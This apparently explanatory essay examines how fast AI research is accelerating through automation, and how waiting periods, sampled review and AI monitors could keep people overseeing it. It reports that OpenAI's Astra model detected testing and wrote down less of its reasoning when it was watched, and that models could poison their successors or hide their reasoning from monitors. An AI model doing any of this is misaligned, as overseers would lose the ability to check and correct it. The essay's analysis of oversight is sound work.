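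Other parts of Lambert's essay have aged less well. He discussed why AI knew so much but had discovered nothing, a question people often asked in 2025. OpenAI's models have since solved a series of open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because proofs can be checked, and Lambert expected AI to do well wherever it gets a clean signal. His expectation that people and AI would work together has held up, but he also expected unremarkable progress, and working together doesn't rule out faster progress. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people tend to stay involved by planning at higher and higher levels, and that progress could still speed up enough to feel like an explosion.

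### When forecasters expect people to become unnecessary

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, is based on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Most expected AI to progress gradually from assistant to autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which shows that they took the possibility seriously, but not that they thought it likely.

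Clark made a more definite forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. The forecast is about what AI could do and doesn't cover how fast progress would be before then.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast of when AI could replace human researchers therefore depends heavily on how much progress has sped up while they are still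 needed.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text that wasn't in the collection, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase.

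GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. A difference of about ten percentage points separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solves problems mathematicians have worked on for years.

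In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes less than eleven months at the new rate, compared with more than six years at the old one.

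More computing power is one possible cause. Loss usually follows a scaling law, a regular relationship with the computing power used in training:

$$L - L_{\min} \propto C^{-b}$$

$L$ is the loss, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss possible on that text, $C$ is computing power and $b$ is a constant. If $C$ grows at a steady rate, the loss falls more slowly as it approaches the minimum. To make the loss fall seven times as fast with computing power alone, the growth rate of $C$ would have to rise at least sevenfold. A company that had been doubling $C$ every year would have to multiply it by 128 each year instead. Nobody could keep that up, but a company with a lot of unused capacity might manage it for a few months.

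That may be roughly what happened. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had built up, and used the chips it already had for several larger training runs. gw thinks this should be the default explanation unless a better one is found, but doesn't claim it is certain.

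OpenAI itself gives a similar explanation in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI is well placed to know, but it gives no breakdown.

The earlier stall also makes the factor of seven hard to interpret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter essay, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If some of the 2026 gains would otherwise have come in 2024 and 2025, the average over the whole period is a fairer baseline. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

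According to the same essay, Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a drop in 2026.

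Loss also leaves out the later stages of training. In most of those years OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and warned that loss doesn't register this kind of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

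| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the two reasoning models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore needn't mean anything like a sevenfold change in how fast AI becomes more useful.

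The capability indices don't show the same break. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesised in a research note on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a long string of output tokens, so one that predicts each token better may not gain as much from reasoning at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the note.

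The record shows that one part of AI progress can speed up sharply under human direction, with AI contributing only a smaller share. It is much weaker evidence that AI is already driving the acceleration. Pachocki thinks that could change soon. Results in mathematics came very suddenly once OpenAI's models reached a certain level, and he thinks a similar surge of pretraining ideas could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He argues that people in deep learning have often missed simple insights for years. But testing a pretraining idea takes chips, which checking a proof mostly doesn't.

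### Anthropic's steeper trend

Anthropic's models show an acceleration in capability itself. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. How much steeper the new trend looks depends on where it starts:

| Trend changes at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
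| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio is based on a jump between two models announced two months apart, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out just after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line.

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible said in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic shared more details with external reviewers but withheld them from the public as research-sensitive, so most outsiders can't check the claim. It also argued that any AI contribution would have come from earlier models and so wouldn't be evidence about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should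 speed it up more.

By autumn there was more evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used scores for unreleased models as well as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter essay, quotes the assessment's main findings. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

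The Indian Express reports that people were still in charge while this happened. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Yet the essay that quotes METR puts a twofold speed-up several months earlier than *AI 2027* does.

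OpenAI described a similar mix in its second report on research acceleration, after the one in September. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company said people were still a core part of the research.

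METR also considered what caused Anthropic's acceleration:

- It is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't responsible. Kaplan's figures fit this to some extent, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many used far fewer.
- It thinks causes other than AI assistance, which could include human ideas, probably played a large role in late 2025. That agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.
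- It attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's tentative figure as about 80%.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from catching up with those companies.

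nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has been running since 2024, makes a specific argument of this kind. The best scores in the whole industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's own scores didn't. Anthropic's trend broke in late 2025 instead, and by a similar factor. Each company has sped up once. So Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did, and AI assistance may have had little to do with it.

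Most measures show that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. An index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the acceleration. It happened because people found a better way to train models, which alone nearly doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index.

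If Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting reinforcement learning late, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate until someone finds another method. If it came from AI assistance, the rate should keep increasing as the models improve, at least while the improvements outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish a single jump in the rate from a gradual increase. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

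### How much faster staff have to work

If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, AI progress speeds up by less than four times, because experiments still need chips and some progress comes from bigger training runs. How much it speeds up is disputed. Anthropic said in April that doubling overall progress would require AI to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then. Its staff had just reported that AI made them about four times as productive, so this implies that they would have to become about 40 times as productive.

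For Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that about 5 times would be enough. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. All three are about the same quantity if "productive" means the speed at which people would have to work, without any AI, to get as much done as they now do with it. In his simplified model, if that speed is $s$ times normal, then

$$\text{pace of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,s^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

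The exponent of 0.55 reflects how much research depends on people's work; the rest depends on experiments. In the model, two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and faster staff speed up only the algorithms. With $s$ at 4, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace requires an $s$ of 5.3.

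The table uses his formula for all three positions, changing only the exponent so that each row gives a doubling at the stated speed. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic may use formulas of a different shape, so their rows are approximate.

| Staff speed needed to double the pace | Exponent | Pace at 1.55 times | Pace at 4 times | Pace at 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (Greenblatt) | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
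| 8 (AI Futures model) | 0.44 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 40 (implied by Anthropic) | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A fourfold gain therefore multiplies the pace of progress by between 1.3 and 1.8. By Greenblatt's estimate, Anthropic was already close to the doubling that it treats as dramatic acceleration, though by its own estimate it was still well short of it.

Different estimates of software's share of AI progress can explain most of the gap between 5 and 8. Davidson and Houlden put the share at about half, not two-thirds, and using half in Greenblatt's formula raises the speed needed for a doubling from 5.3 to 7.4 times. Reaching Anthropic's figure of 40 takes a much larger change. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, but even an exponent of 0.3 raises the speed needed to only 21 times, and 0.7 lowers it to 3.7.

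Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant something else by productivity, such as the number of projects finished, and extra projects speed up progress less than extra speed does. In April he guessed that AI's help at Anthropic was equivalent to working at only about 1.55 times normal speed, which gives a pace of about 1.2. If he came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, he would halve his estimate of the time until AI matches people's contribution to AI research, from about five years to two and a half. He would do so mostly because he had concluded that AI was more capable than he had thought, not because he expected faster progress afterwards.

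METR's later estimate provides a rough check. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That would require staff to work about 4 times as fast by Greenblatt's conversion, 6 times by the AI Futures model's, and 24 times by the one that Anthropic's statement implies. Even the staff's own October figure was only around 12 times, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure of 24 therefore looks much too high, unless AI also speeds up progress in ways that don't involve the staff.

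But if nostalgebraist is mostly right and AI accounts for only a fifth of the increase, then under the three conversions staff would need to work only 1.6, 1.8 or 2.9 times as fast, and Greenblatt's guess from April would be nearly enough. Better productivity surveys wouldn't settle the dispute by themselves, because the right conversion also depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

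## What happens to the pace when people are kept involved on purpose

These estimates all concern people whose work AI can't yet do, and that group should shrink as AI improves. But a company might also keep people in its research because it wants a human to make certain decisions or because the law requires one, and better AI doesn't remove either reason.

### People AI can't replace and people a company keeps

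One way to tell whether a person is kept involved on purpose or because AI does the work worse is to ask what would change if the next model were better at the job. If a researcher chooses experiments because AI chooses them badly, the company will hand over the choice once a model does it better. If an executive approves every large training run because someone has to answer for it, a better model might improve the briefing but wouldn't replace the executive, who could still be approving runs after full automation.

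Some jobs keep people involved partly because the work is hard to automate and partly because others want a person to decide. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes how laboratories divide computing power among research directions through bureaucracy and internal politics, and predicts that this will be much harder to automate than coding. Even if a model could propose the best division, the team leaders who lost out might not accept it unless a person had made the decision.

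In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the later stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, models can fully improve themselves, computing power sets the pace almost entirely, and human engineers move into oversight and verification. Computing power can dominate the pace like this only if verification is quick or the research doesn't wait for it. If every step has to wait for people to verify it, they help set the pace too.

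### Where the approval comes

Suppose a fully automated laboratory needs 100 experiments in a row to design a new model. Each experiment takes a tenth of a day, and a 30-day training run follows the last one, so a new model takes 40 days. The table shows the effect of adding human approval at different points.

| Human approval | Days per model | Models a year | Models a year if AI's part takes a tenth as long |
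|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 9.1 | 91 |
| One day for each experiment | 140 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| One week for each training run | 47 | 7.8 | 33 |
| 75 days for each new model | 115 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A one-day approval for each experiment slows this laboratory more than a 75-day approval for each model, because it happens a hundred times. In the last column, approvals take up most of the time, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company could cut the waiting from 100 days to five by having people approve plans for 20 experiments at once, but they would then be approving experiments whose design depends on results nobody has seen yet.

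The three positions also let people catch different problems. Someone who approves each experiment can stop a dangerous one before it runs, but may not notice where the series is heading. Someone who approves the finished model can test what it does only after the research that produced it is over.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule of the last type. The essay, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for a law covering the leading AI companies. One is a speed limit meant to stop AI from building its own successors with no human intervention or understanding. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it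 substantially. The company could use the new model for safety work in the meantime, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Even if AI could develop the next model instantly, 60 to 90 days would still pass before each model could help build its successor. That allows about four to six generations a year. A fixed minimum time per generation also rules out a mathematical singularity, as Ord's argument about feedback loops implies.

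The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. With four to six generations a year, efficiency would grow 16-fold to 64-fold a year if each generation were twice as efficient as the last, and ten-thousand-fold to a million-fold if each were ten times as efficient. To keep growth from exceeding the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, each generation could improve by at most 26% with four generations a year, or 16% with six.

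Under another of Amodei's principles, according to Diario TI, the government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This is closer to a limit on the size of each step. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest values for them. Chan and colleagues list the more direct option of limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, for policymakers to consider.

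The wait also leaves a company free to continue its research with older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the wait's effect with the AI Futures Project's model. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the median result, a 60-to-90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain.

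If the rule covers every small improvement, the company always does its research with AI that is two or three months old. This slows research only a little when progress is slow. At 2.5-fold growth a year, today's best model is about 1.2 times as efficient as one from 75 days ago. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 6.6 times as efficient. A fixed delay therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which may be part of the reason the later milestone slips further.

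Real companies release models in distinct steps. The phrase "significantly greater" could matter a great deal, because a company might avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day delay throughout a takeoff would push back the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

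Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. This assumes that all progress stops during each wait, so it overstates the delay. Häggström accepts this because he is arguing that even 84 days is far too little and that Anthropic should stop altogether.

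The waiting period keeps people usefully involved only if they spend it studying the new model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so one outside study of one question could take up the whole period.

### Reviewing a sample

A company could keep its pace by letting research run and having people review a random sample of it afterwards. If they review a fraction $f$ of the experiments, and $k$ experiments have something seriously wrong with them, the chance that people see at least one of those is

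$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Suppose people review one experiment in a thousand. If 3,000 experiments share the same fault, the reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 100 faulty experiments the chance is under 10%, and with a single one it is 0.1%.

Sampling can therefore show that agents often cheat on experiments, but it will almost always miss a rare event, and some of the dangers are rare. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors, and it might need to succeed only once. Companies can improve the odds of catching such an event by having software choose what people look at. Anthropic does this to select about 50 agent transcripts a week for human reviewers, but people then see only what the software flags as suspicious.

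### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring approval for every model doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what they approve, because there may be far too much to read. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, based on a leading model writing about 1,000 tokens a second on recent chips. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write roughly ten thousand times as much as the people could read. Lermen expects this ratio to reach a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's computing power.

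People would therefore have to rely on summaries. At the first ratio, each 500-word page would have to cover about five million tokens of work.

This comparison probably overstates the problem. Managers don't read their researchers' every thought, and much of what agents write is closer to thinking aloud than to results. People mainly need to examine the decisions that shape the next model, and there are far fewer of those. But picking them out of a trillion tokens takes judgement, and AI would do most of that judging.

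The reviewers may also put in less effort over time. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, where people check less carefully once the results keep turning out right. False alarms also make people less careful. Even a correct alarm may not help much, because people can know that a model has misbehaved without knowing how to fix it.

Chan and colleagues raise a slower problem. As people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. An executive who approves training runs in 2026 may have spent years running them. A successor who has only read AI-written reports would have the same authority but much less ability to use it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a metaphorical car that teaches itself to fly and builds a joystick for its driver. The people at the controls can explain what the car did, but none of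 them designed it.

Some reviews already have little power to stop anything. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Astra model. The company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, which was expensive. But Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

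*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, questions whether Amodei's proposed risk reports and audits would be effective. Mowshowitz thinks a company could game a required report fairly easily. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't fully delivered the employee-level access they promised outside evaluators, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

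### Using AI to help people review

When AI produces more work than people can review, the best answer is to have AI do most of the reading. Monitors that use little compute could check everything and pass uncertain cases to more capable monitors, which could pass the cases they can't settle to people. An AI reviewer can also rerun an experiment in full, which a busy person rarely does.

People would then need to check the AI reviewer, which is a much smaller job than checking the research. Suppose they thoroughly examine 3,000 items picked at random from those the reviewer passed, which would take about 40 people a week at half an hour per item. If they find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the passed items is faulty. The same sample size is enough whether the agents produce a million items or a trillion, so volume by itself doesn't make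 human review meaningless.

The method depends on people recognising a fault when they see one, the ability that Chan and colleagues expect them to lose. It also provides little information about very rare faults, which can still be numerous, since a fault that occurs in one of every thousand cases would occur a billion times in a trillion cases.

Lermen has other doubts about AI reviewers. Many of them work by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But models don't always reason there, and an automated researcher might replace the written reasoning with something faster that nobody can read. Safety research also still has to produce a trustworthy AI reviewer. Lermen expects automation to help that research less than it helps capabilities, because a model's honesty is much harder to score than its ability to write code.

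The AI researcher Boaz Barak is more hopeful about monitoring. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, another of Mowshowitz's essays, Barak wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep well-behaved AI systems ahead of badly behaved ones. He thinks the current path won't achieve this. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. AI-assisted review might therefore work best alongside a waiting period, which would give people time to test the reviewer before relying on it to review the next generation of AI.

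### Pressure to cut the review

A company that waits 75 days while its rival doesn't will fall behind, and it will fall further behind as research speeds up. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a rival could make about two years' worth of progress at today's pace during one wait. The company that waits would fall behind by less than that, because it could keep working with its older models. But it would be most tempted to shorten the wait when research was fastest, which is also when people would have the most to check.

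Companies have already allowed for this in their own rules. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei has committed Anthropic to 14 days, though he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about this pressure, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories.

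The letter doesn't ask for a pause, so people could sign it without believing a slowdown was necessary yet. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies worry about the pace, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit.

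Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report standard figures on how much of their research AI does, and could place auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. Governments could also develop ways to verify that rivals are complying with an agreement, and ways to pause particular AI research work in a data centre without shutting it all down. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

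International competition may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. If American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it. Lifland argues that the lead isn't long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

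### Thresholds based on full autonomy

A rule that slows AI research needs a defined trigger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if pacing becomes necessary, governments should define the threshold at which automated research poses severe risks, then encourage companies that cross it to move resources away from the most dangerous work. Full automation is a tempting threshold because it sounds clear.

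In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't close to fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disputes the second claim, arguing that AI could greatly speed up progress before full automation and that this could create the same dangers. In its example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the overall direction.

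By the earlier estimates, progress could at first be 3 to 14 times as fast if choosing the direction is 10% of the work. The company would still be below a threshold set at full automation.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. But it objected to the argument, which could give false reassurance about a stronger model.

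A rule that applies only when AI research runs with no human involvement might never take effect, because a company could avoid it by having one person approve each model without reading anything. Token approvals wouldn't get around a rule that applies once AI can do every research task, but progress may already be many times faster by then.

Amodei's waiting period avoids both problems because it depends on how much more capable a new model is, not on whether people took part in building it. A government could also use the indicators that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress itself. The pace matters most, but it is hard to measure early enough to act on. METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was too uncertain to tell with confidence whether a rule that applied once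 the pace doubled would already have covered Anthropic.
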